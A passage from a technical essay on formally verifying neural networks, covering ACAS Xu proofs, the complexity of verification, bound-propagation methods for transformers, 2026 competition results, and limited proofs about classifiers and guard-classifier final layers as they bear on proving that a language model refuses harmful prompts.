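| Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
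| Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours | 372,903 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks | 8 hours | 52,080 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advise "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours | 58,914 |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours | 116,697 |
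| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | Timeout for 1 network | – | – |

The properties define each situation with numbers. "Straight ahead and approaching", for example, means a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an angle of at most 0.06 radians to either side, a heading almost directly towards the aircraft, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The strong-turn query that timed out allowed any direction, any heading and distances from 0 to 60,760 feet. Solving time therefore seems to depend on the size of the input class as well as the size of the network, though Katz and colleagues also attribute the timeout to the particular network.

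Of the two violated properties, the one about the worst score failed for 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was too strict. The counterexample for "weak left" was a real error, because the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

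Wu and colleagues later reported proof certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. The certificates had more than 1.46 million branches in total, an average of about 13,000 each. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of these branches, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest.

Exact verification worked here because the network had few inputs, each with a physical meaning. Engineers could describe a dangerous encounter as a range of distances, angles and speeds. Every point in that range was an encounter that could happen, so every counterexample was a situation in which the network could fail. The engineers could also write down what the network should do and compare it with the original table. Prompts offer none of these advantages, because of the embedding gap and because nobody has a table of correct responses.

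A small number of inputs also makes it practical to divide the input class itself into smaller boxes. Marabou does this by default when it runs on several processors and the network has up to ten inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes. Cutting each of the 4,096 numbers that represent a single token in Llama-3.1-8B into ten pieces would give 10⁴⁰⁹⁶. That model also has about 459,000 feed-forward units for every token in the prompt (14,336 in each of 32 layers), compared with 300 units in an ACAS Xu network.

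Even the successful proofs cover only the network's advice. They don't show that an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision, which also depends on how aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

### Why no method is fast for every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a violation, if there is one, has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, but that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The argument shows that a network can represent any problem of a type called 3-SAT, which is itself NP-complete. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as this one, from Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*:

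(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Simple pieces of a network can then do the work of the logical words:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
- "and" becomes a sum. The formula above has three parts in brackets, so it is true exactly when the three results add up to 3.

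If B and C are 1, the output is 3 whatever A and D are, so the formula has a solution. If A and C are 1 while B and D are 0, the middle part fails and the output is 2. The output can be 3 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that checks whether the network can output 3 also solves the 3-SAT problem. If it were fast on every network, it would be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

Because a network accepts any number as input, the construction also has to rule out values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by adding, for each input x and a very small number ε, the expression

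ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that this doesn't work. For x = 0.5 the expression is 0, which meets the requirement, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 does. They replace it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. They also fill a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that violations have short certificates. The original argument used the counterexample itself but didn't show that one can always write it down with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of the state of each ReLU. Once these states are known, only a linear problem remains, and computers can solve linear problems quickly. The theorem itself is correct, and only its first proof had flaws.

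Sälzer and Lange prove that verifying a property of a ReLU network remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT, even if the network has a single hidden layer and one output, or if its weights take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Limiting the number of ReLUs to a fixed maximum makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but large networks have many ReLUs.

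The theorem concerns the hardest networks, and a given network may be much easier to verify, as the ACAS Xu results show. A violation always has a short certificate, but verifying refusal requires a proof that no violation exists, and that may need a very long certificate.

### What attention adds

This method relies on ReLU having two linear cases. Bollig describes the language of such problems as linear real arithmetic, in which variables may be added, compared and multiplied by constants. Known methods can decide whether any statement in this language is true, but the attention steps in a transformer cannot be expressed in it.

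To set how much one position in the text draws on another, the model computes a number from each position and multiplies the two. Both numbers depend on the prompt, so the product contains nonlinear terms such as x₁x₂. Softmax, which is also nonlinear, turns these products into weights, and the model multiplies the weights by other numbers that depend on the prompt. Many recent models also multiply two computed values in their feed-forward steps.

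A product of two variables stays nonlinear even after a program splits the problem into cases. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, the program can cut this square into smaller squares and enclose x₁x₂ between flat surfaces on each one. Halving the sides of the squares reduces the largest error to a quarter, but the error never reaches zero. With enough squares, the program can still prove a property that holds by a positive margin everywhere. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the splitting may never end.

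For a property about the top-scoring token, the verifier can leave out the softmax after the last layer because it doesn't change the order of the scores. The verifier must still handle the softmax inside each attention step. The exact solver in Marabou 2.0 handles eight types of function, including ReLU and maximum, but neither softmax nor products of two variables, for which the tool can only compute enclosing bounds. Its mode for refining such bounds step by step covers only two other smooth functions, sigmoid and tanh. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that researchers haven't yet settled exactly how hard verification is for networks with smooth functions, though it is at least as hard as for ReLU networks.

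### Can a program always decide?

Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. Whether transformer verification is undecidable depends on the assumptions. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which read a text and return a verdict, as a guard classifier does. They asked whether a program can determine, for any given encoder, if it accepts at least one text. A safety check fits this form if "accept" means letting a forbidden text through.

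| Length of the text | Arithmetic | Can a program always decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | No |
| Unlimited | Number of digits grows slowly with the text | No |
| At most n tokens | Any that a computer can carry out | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete or harder |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and some provably need more than polynomial time. A problem with a length limit also becomes this hard if the limit is so large that the input size includes only the limit's digits, not a text of that length.

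The proof of undecidability uses a tiling problem, which asks whether square tiles from a given set of designs can fill a triangle of some size, with a given first and last tile and rules about which designs may lie next to each other. No program can decide this for every set of designs. Sälzer and colleagues write a tiling as a text, row by row, with one symbol for each tile. They then construct an encoder that works out each tile's row and column, uses attention to look up its neighbours and checks the rules. The encoder accepts a text if and only if the text describes a valid tiling, so a program that could decide whether any given encoder accepts at least one text could also decide the tiling problem.

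With a fixed number of bits, the encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations. A very long accepted text therefore contains stretches that can be cut without changing the verdict. If the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one below a certain length, so a program needs to search only up to that length. That length is exponential in the size of the encoder, so the result has little practical use.

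The undecidability proof relies on idealised attention, in which the highest-scoring position receives all the weight. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether undecidability also holds for softmax attention, which real models use. Models that write text before they answer are more powerful than encoders. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, cite work showing that transformers with such a chain of thought can carry out any computation, given unlimited space. Jiang and colleagues instead verify programs in C-RASP, a small, simpler language for the kinds of counting and comparing that transformers can learn. One such program checks whether the brackets in a text match by counting opening and closing brackets up to each position. They translate the programs into a form that SMT-based tools can check. Each test problem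 took at most 300 seconds, including the time to learn the program from examples. But they have no general way to convert a trained language model into C-RASP, so their proofs don't apply to the models people use.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

People often argue that nobody can ever prove that a language model refuses. They cite Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. They reason that the theorem applies because a language model is a program and refusing is a property of its output.

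Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, including programs with unlimited memory that may never stop. We can still prove things about a particular program, such as one that refuses every request.

A deployed language model is also much more limited than the programs in the theorem. Its parameters are fixed, it accepts a limited number of tokens, it calculates with a fixed number of bits, and its software stops each response at a maximum length. There are therefore finitely many prompts and finitely many possible responses to each. If a program can check whether a response is acceptable, it can in principle check every possible response to every prompt and report whether the property holds. This makes the property decidable, but checking every case is impossible in practice, as the count for just 20 added tokens showed.

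Rice's theorem becomes more relevant if a model can write and run programs with unlimited time and storage, because its behaviour can then depend on whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Even then, the theorem rules out only verifiers that always give a correct answer. A sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible, and Sälzer and colleagues say the same about their own undecidability result.

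## Computing bounds through a transformer

Nearly all work on verifying transformers relies on bound propagation, which computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer, and checks whether the output's range satisfies the property.

### Intervals

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b. To find the smallest possible y, the program takes the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative one. If W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, the limits are

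l_y = W⁺l_x + W⁻u_x + b,

u_y = W⁺u_x + W⁻l_x + b.

For a ReLU, the program applies the function to both limits. All this takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

Intervals gave only m ≥ −0.5 for the two-ReLU network from the previous section, where −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they depend on the same x and so can't both be 1.

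This kind of error grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that turns x₁ and x₂ into their sum and their difference. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, adding the two results gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. Every two such layers double the overestimate. After 20 layers the computed range is 1,024 times too wide, even though the network is entirely linear.

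### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this loss by bounding each number with linear functions of the input instead of constants. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. If the value x going into the ReLU can be negative or positive, so that l < 0 < u, the lines are

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line connects the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. If x can't change sign, the ReLU is already linear and needs no relaxation.

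In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Substituting both into the margin gives

m ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

The x cancels out, and the property is proved without splitting into cases.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It first writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the coefficient is negative and its lower line if the coefficient is positive, substitutes the formula for the previous layer, and repeats until only the network's input is left. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find because each input is at one of its two limits. The method also requires l and u for every hidden unit, which it can find by starting the same backward calculation at that unit.

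Linear bounds are tighter than intervals but usually not exact. For the three-ReLU network in the first section, intervals gave an output of at most 2. Linear bounds give

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5,

which is just enough to prove "at most 1.5". The true maximum is 1, so a property such as "at most 1.2" would still come back as "unknown".

### Optimising the bounds

The slope λ of the lower line is a free choice, and a poor choice can be costly. For an upper bound on m in the two-ReLU network, the lower lines λ₁x and −λ₂x give

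m ≤ 1.5 − (λ₁ − λ₂)x.

This bound can be as high as 2.5 when λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, but equal slopes bring it down to 1.5, the exact maximum. The α-CROWN method treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimization can stop at any point and the bound remains sound.

β-CROWN adds the case splits described in the previous section. Suppose one branch of the search assumes x ≥ 0, and the linear lower bound on the margin there is 1 + x. Over the whole box from −1 to 1, the minimum of this bound is 0, but it occurs at x = −1, which the branch excludes. Because x isn't negative in this branch, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the function, so 1 + x − βx is also a valid lower bound. With β = 1 it equals 1 everywhere, which is the correct minimum for the branch. The program optimises the β values together with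 the slopes.

Splitting makes a large difference in practice. In the main track of the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues, a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple used CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting and proved 544 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Another family of tools uses zonotopes, which describe a set of values as a centre plus a sum of terms that each vary between −1 and 1. In the two-ReLU network, the two hidden units become

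h₁ = ¼ + x/2 + e₁/4,

h₂ = ¼ − x/2 + e₂/4,

where e₁ and e₂ are new terms for the approximation error. Adding them cancels x and puts m between 0.5 and 1.5, which is the exact range. An appendix to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes to verify language models. It passes them through linear layers exactly and encloses each nonlinear function with a linear approximation and an error interval. It then checks whether the final set overlaps the set of forbidden outputs. However, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, note that ordinary zonotopes can't represent softmax precisely. Richer versions can describe more complicated shapes, but extracting bounds from them has required solvers whose running time grows exponentially, a problem that Winninger and colleagues try to avoid with an optimisation method.

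### Where a transformer loses precision

A transformer layer first multiplies the numbers at each position by three weight matrices, producing a query q, a key k and a value v. These steps are linear, so linear bounds pass through them without loss. To compute the attention score between two positions, the layer then multiplies matching query and key entries, which isn't a linear step, sums the products and divides by a constant.

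To bound such a product, a verifier can use the fact that neither q − l_q nor u_k − k is ever negative, so multiplying them gives a result of at least 0. Expanding this product and rearranging gives

qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k.

If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the plane q − k + 1 is an upper bound on their product. It is exact wherever q = −1 or k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the true product is −1 and a plain interval bound is 1. In general, the error is (q − l_q)(u_k − k), where l_q is the lower limit of q and u_k is the upper limit of k. The error is largest when q is at its upper limit and k is at its lower limit, where it equals the product of the two ranges' widths. In this example, that is 2 × 2 = 4.

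The other two limits give a second plane, −q + k + 1. It is exact at the problem corner, where it equals −1, but it reaches 3 at the opposite corner. The lower of the two planes at each point is 1 − |q − k|, which is exact at all four corners but is still 1 instead of 0 at the centre.

After computing the scores, the model converts them into weights with softmax. If there are two positions whose scores can each vary between −1 and 1, either weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. The weights always add up to 1, but a verifier that bounds them separately doesn't use this fact, so their sum appears to lie between 0.24 and 1.76. If both positions have the value 5, the output of the attention step is always 5, but the separate ranges put it between 1.2 and 8.8. Linear bounds can preserve some of the dependence between the weights, but not all of it. The model also multiplies the weights by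 the values, which requires another set of product bounds.

The next step, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the numbers at a position and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, but the divisor depends on all the numbers at once and may be small. If the standard deviation is known only to lie between 0.1 and 1, the normalisation could multiply the numbers, and the errors in their bounds, by anything from 1 to 10. Researchers often remove this step from the models they verify. One common replacement is batch normalisation, which uses fixed averages from training and is therefore linear once training has finished. A proof about the modified model doesn't apply to a model with ordinary layer normalisation, so the results are harder to transfer to existing language models.

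The feed-forward step also adds errors, and the sequence repeats in every layer. Wider ranges going into a layer make its product and softmax bounds looser, which widens the ranges for the next layer.

One possible shortcut is to limit how much each layer can amplify a small change in its input, which is called a Lipschitz bound. If each of 32 layers can at most double a change, the whole network can multiply it by at most 2³², or about 4 billion, and this bound is too loose to prove anything. Agarwal and colleagues add that enforcing tight limits during training would force a model to spread its attention evenly, which prevents it from picking out the one position that matters. They also point out that these limits apply to distances between embeddings, while the property to be proved is about texts.

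### Choosing between two planes

Keeping both planes for every product would be more precise, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially from step to step. An earlier method, CrownBaF, always uses the first plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, present a method called BuFFeT that chooses a suitable mixture instead. They start from the observation that the lower of two values can be written with a ReLU:

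min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Replacing this ReLU by a lower line with slope α, as in CROWN, turns the bound back into a single plane:

(1 − α)U₁ + αU₂.

For the example above, the plane is 1 + (1 − 2α)(q − k). An α of 0 gives the first plane and an α of 1 gives the second. With α = ½, the bound is 1 everywhere, the same as for plain intervals. The best α depends on how the rest of the network uses the product.

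The faster of BuFFeT's two versions, r-BuFFeT, picks one of the two planes for each product with a rule from ordinary ReLU verification. The rule compares how far U₁ − U₂ can go above and below zero. But under the paper's formula, both distances always equal the width of one range times the width of the other, so the rule as written would always end in a tie. The program's results differ from CrownBaF's, so it presumably computes the range of U₁ − U₂ differently or has a way to break ties.

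The slower version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts every α to raise the lower bound on the margin and stops once the bound is positive. This margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, which has the same form as the refusal margin. In one example where CrownBaF's bound was negative, o-BuFFeT reached a positive bound after about 800 steps.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight were transformers with 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers, 8 attention heads and 512 numbers per position, all without the division step in their normalisation. The other two were copies of TinyBERT, a compact language model with 4 layers. Each model had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400. In each task, the embedding of one word could move by up to a distance ε while the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The researchers searched for the largest ε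 at which each version could prove that the model's classification wouldn't change.

With one layer, the three methods performed about equally on one of the two datasets, and BuFFeT was slightly ahead on the other. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified distances up to 1.8 times as large as CrownBaF's, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT the largest gain was about 2.7 times. o-BuFFeT did noticeably worse on only one of the 1,400 tasks. One would expect the advantage to grow with depth because, when only one word varies, few of the query-key products in the first layer have two uncertain factors. Attention in that layer then spreads the uncertainty to every position, so the product bounds matter much more in later layers.

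The extra precision takes far more time. The table shows the average time per task, in seconds, on two graphics processors for models trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

| Model | CrownBaF | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.7 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.7 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.1 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.5 |

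Both CrownBaF and o-BuFFeT become much slower as models get deeper, although the ratio between their times stays fairly stable, as Liu and colleagues stress. Going from one layer to six increased the time about 190-fold for CrownBaF and 170-fold for o-BuFFeT.

A larger certified distance doesn't necessarily cover more sentences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words, which is the embedding gap again. They suggest combining their method with boxes fitted to actual rewordings. Even then, varying a single word covers far fewer inputs than are available to an attacker, who can add 20 tokens of any kind.

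### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The 2026 competition included networks of very different sizes. The table lists seven groups of problems and the number in each that α,β-CROWN settled, with either a proof or a counterexample.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Main operations | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | ReLU | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | ReLU | 32 of 32 |
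| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Convolution, some attention | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Convolution, ReLU, maximum | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Convolution, ReLU | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Attention, softmax | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Weights and activations of ±1 | 36 of 45 |

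Exact verification of the ACAS Xu properties has become much faster. Some originally took days to check, but α,β-CROWN and two other tools have since settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each.

The two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like tokens, are tiny. One has two layers and 4 patches per image, and the other has three layers and 16 patches. Both have three attention heads and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. They classify small colour pictures into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. The property to prove is that the label stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 1/255, which is one brightness step. With 100 seconds per case, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, proved 111.

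A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time would probably not be caught, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with a known counterexample. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other problems. α,β-CROWN received one, and Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding agent in two months, received none.

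VGGNet16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as these transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, at least half of them in under ten seconds. Its parameters are in convolutions, which are linear and do not loosen the bounds by themselves, and its other operations, ReLU and maximum, are piecewise linear. Some of the 18 properties allow a change to only one pixel, which leaves at most three input values that can vary, regardless of network size. The image generators are another example of how much the input class matters. They have up to 68 million parameters and some contain a vision transformer, but only five inputs may vary, each within a small range.

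The comparison isn't entirely fair to the transformers, because the benchmark's designers also removed every case that a basic linear-bound method could prove, so the remaining 200 are harder than average. The traffic sign classifiers show more clearly that some operations are hard to verify. Their weights and activations are restricted to +1 and −1, so a small change can make a value jump from one to the other. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples for these networks, but no tool proved any property.

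Readers can learn little from a claim that someone has verified a network with 100 million parameters unless they also know how many inputs could vary and by how much, how many nonlinear layers the values passed through, and which operations those layers used.

### Spreading the work over several processors

Memory is another limit. A linear-bound program has to store the network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds, and standard programs keep all of it on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models on many processors, and tested them on two processors.

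The first, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficients between the processors. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, it cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. In deeper networks, the program uses plain intervals for some hidden units to avoid constant communication between processors. The bounds differed from those of the single-processor version by 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by more than 750 in a six-layer network. They were still sound but too loose to be useful.

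The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. The processors assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before computing that layer and delete it afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. For example, a network with eight layers of 4,096 units needed 10.2 gigabytes per processor instead of 16.7.

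These savings disappear once the program optimises slopes and splits cases, because it then stores a separate slope for each unit, for each output it compares and for each case it handles at once. In one small digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two processors increased peak memory slightly, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes. One of the competition's vision transformers has 0.3 megabytes of weights, but verifying it took about a gigabyte. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes between processors.

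A language model has as many outputs to compare as there are tokens in its vocabulary, which is about 128,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. Storing a four-byte slope for each combination of a vocabulary entry and one of the model's 459,000 feed-forward units would take 235 gigabytes per prompt token for a single case. A verifier could share slopes between competing tokens or rule out the competitors in batches, but this would make the bounds looser or the computation longer.

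### The distance to a large language model

More memory wouldn't solve the problem of precision. A sound verifier can always compute some range for a large model's output, even using intervals alone. But to prove a refusal, the range has to be narrow enough to keep the margin between tokens positive, and that margin is typically only a few units.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, compared with 6 layers and 512 numbers in the largest model that Liu and colleagues tested. With a prompt of 100 tokens, its attention steps involve about 1.3 billion products. If an early token can vary, most of these products have two uncertain factors by the second layer. The model's normalisation also involves division, and its feed-forward steps multiply computed values together. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen cited by Ladner and colleagues, works towards a zonotope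 method for large GPT models.

Successful bounds for one forward pass would also cover only the next token. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a verifier could extend the proof one token at a time. After proving that "Sorry" comes first for every prompt in the class, it could add "Sorry" to each prompt and try to prove which token comes second. A fixed refusal of 20 tokens would take 20 such proofs, each over the full input class and each with a positive margin. If two prompts in the class lead to differently worded refusals, the verifier has to split the class where the wording differs and verify each version separately. With random sampling, this approach fails at the first token because a positive margin no longer determines which token comes next.

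## Proofs about part of a model

Verifiers can't yet compute useful bounds for a whole language model, so some researchers prove a property of one component. The component can be a small classifier applied to a language model's output, the last layer of a guard classifier, a single attention head, or a simpler program used in place of the model. Such a proof supports a claim about refusal only if a further argument connects the component to the full system's behavior on a text.

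### Classifiers on top of sentence embeddings

Some safety rules concern a narrow kind of message. A chatbot that must disclose that it isn't human could run a small classifier on every message and print a fixed answer whenever the classifier detects a question such as "Are you a robot?". The large model would play no part in that answer, and the classifier would be small enough to verify.

The safeNLP benchmark tests verifiers on classifiers of this kind. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) introduced it to give researchers a shared benchmark for language, and it was still part of the competition in 2026. It covers the same two tasks as Casadio and colleagues' experiments, robot questions and medical queries. A language model called Sentence-BERT produces the embeddings. Each classifier has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs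 and two outputs, with about 4,200 parameters in total.

Each input class is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a sentence's automatically reworded versions. Suppose three versions of a question had the embeddings (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5). The box would run from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate, which is 0.1 to 0.3 for the first and 0.2 to 0.5 for the second. The classifier must also classify the corner (0.3, 0.5) correctly, although none of the three sentences has that embedding. The convex hull of the three points, which is the triangle between them, would exclude that corner, but computing convex hulls precisely is infeasible when the embeddings have many dimensions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark contains 1,080 of these boxes and allows a verifier 20 seconds for each.

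The unnecessary corners make verification harder. *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper from the group behind safeNLP, reports that verifiers failed when researchers simply drew boxes around the data points. Casadio and colleagues rotate each box to fit its sentences more closely. They also use a search program to find points inside each box that the classifier gets wrong, then train the classifier on those points. This training generally made more boxes verifiable than training on extra reworded sentences or on errors from ordinary boxes of a fixed size.

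Every specification in safeNLP requires the classifier to output the positive class, such as "this is a question about being a robot". A classifier that always output the positive class would pass all 1,080 checks, so a verified classifier also needs an ordinary accuracy test. *ANTONIO* reports an average accuracy of 93% for a two-layer network on the robot questions.

The proofs also start from the 30 numbers and leave Sentence-BERT unverified. Anyone with a particular sentence can run Sentence-BERT and the classifier on it and get the answer without a proof. The proof is useful for untested sentences, but finding out which of them fall inside a verified box requires embedding them first.

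### The last layer of a guard classifier

Ladner and colleagues mention that verified classifiers could screen the input of larger models. Guard classifiers already screen input, but the proofs by Kezins and colleagues cover only the final step of such a classifier, after the last transformer layer.

By that point, the classifier has turned the whole text into a single vector x, called a hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function σ:

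score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a larger input always gives a higher score.

To find the lowest score in a box, a verifier only needs to check one corner, the same one that gives the lower limit in interval bound propagation. Take w = (2, −1) and b = 0, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The lowest-scoring corner is (1, 1), where the sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 and the score is σ(1) = 0.731. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every point in the box, so the verifier returns UNSAT. With a threshold of 0.8, this corner is a counterexample, so the verifier returns SAT. The method is sound and complete for this layer and takes about one multiplication per coordinate.

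The three classifiers were based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each classifier, Kezins and colleagues drew one rotated box around the hidden states of all 10,000 toxic texts, which came from a different dataset than the training data. They also tried grouping the hidden states into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. They used two thresholds, both chosen on a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The balanced threshold gives the best trade-off between missed harmful texts and false alarms. The cautious threshold equals the lowest score of any harmful text in the set, so that the classifier misses none of them. The SAT result mentioned earlier held for both thresholds and both types of box.

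They also tried a probabilistic version, which describes the hidden states of toxic texts as a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so a formula gives the share of the mixture that scores above the threshold. If toxic texts in the example above are centred on (1.5, 0.5), and each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a sum of 1.39, and about 84% of the distribution lies above it. This share is the coverage reported in the table.

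| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Coverage | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| False alarms on 100 harmless texts | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| Cautious threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Coverage | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| False alarms on 100 harmless texts | 59 | 83 | 3 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

BERT and GPT-2 reach almost full coverage at the cautious threshold, but they also flag most of the harmless texts. The coverage figures are for a distribution fitted to toxic texts, not for the texts themselves. BERT has 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.13, even though one of the toxic texts used in the fit scored 0.070 and would get through.

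### Why the boxes had to fail

The last row of the table also explains the SAT results. For each classifier, at least one of the toxic texts scored far below both thresholds. A box that contains the hidden state of such a text contains a counterexample, so no proof was possible for the single boxes or for any cluster's box that includes a low-scoring text. Kezins and colleagues see this as confirmation that the failures are real and not a side effect of the boxes' shape. They are real, but running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed them without verification.

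Removing the misclassified texts before drawing the boxes would make the experiment more informative, but its results would still be limited. The last layer computes a weighted sum, and over a convex hull a weighted sum is always smallest at one of the original points. So if the classifier flags every text in the set, it also flags every point in their convex hull, which can be proved without a verifier. Any counterexample in the box would have to lie outside the hull, where there may be no texts.

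Boxes of hidden states also don't correspond well to harm. GPT-2's single box captured 83% of the toxic texts held back for testing, but its precision was only 56% because many harmless texts fell inside it too. A successful proof for this box would therefore have guaranteed false alarms. Splitting the box into clusters raised precision to about 65% but lowered the share of toxic texts captured to about 61%.

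The largest gap is between the text and the hidden state. Kezins and colleagues prove nothing about the 32 transformer layers that compute the hidden state in the classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker who rewords a request changes its hidden state, which may then lie outside every box. Even an UNSAT result would show only that the classifier flags any text whose hidden state falls inside the box, not that the hidden states of all toxic texts fall there.

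### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Knowing how a model works can make a proof about it much shorter. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights to work out which algorithm it runs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs about a small transformer.

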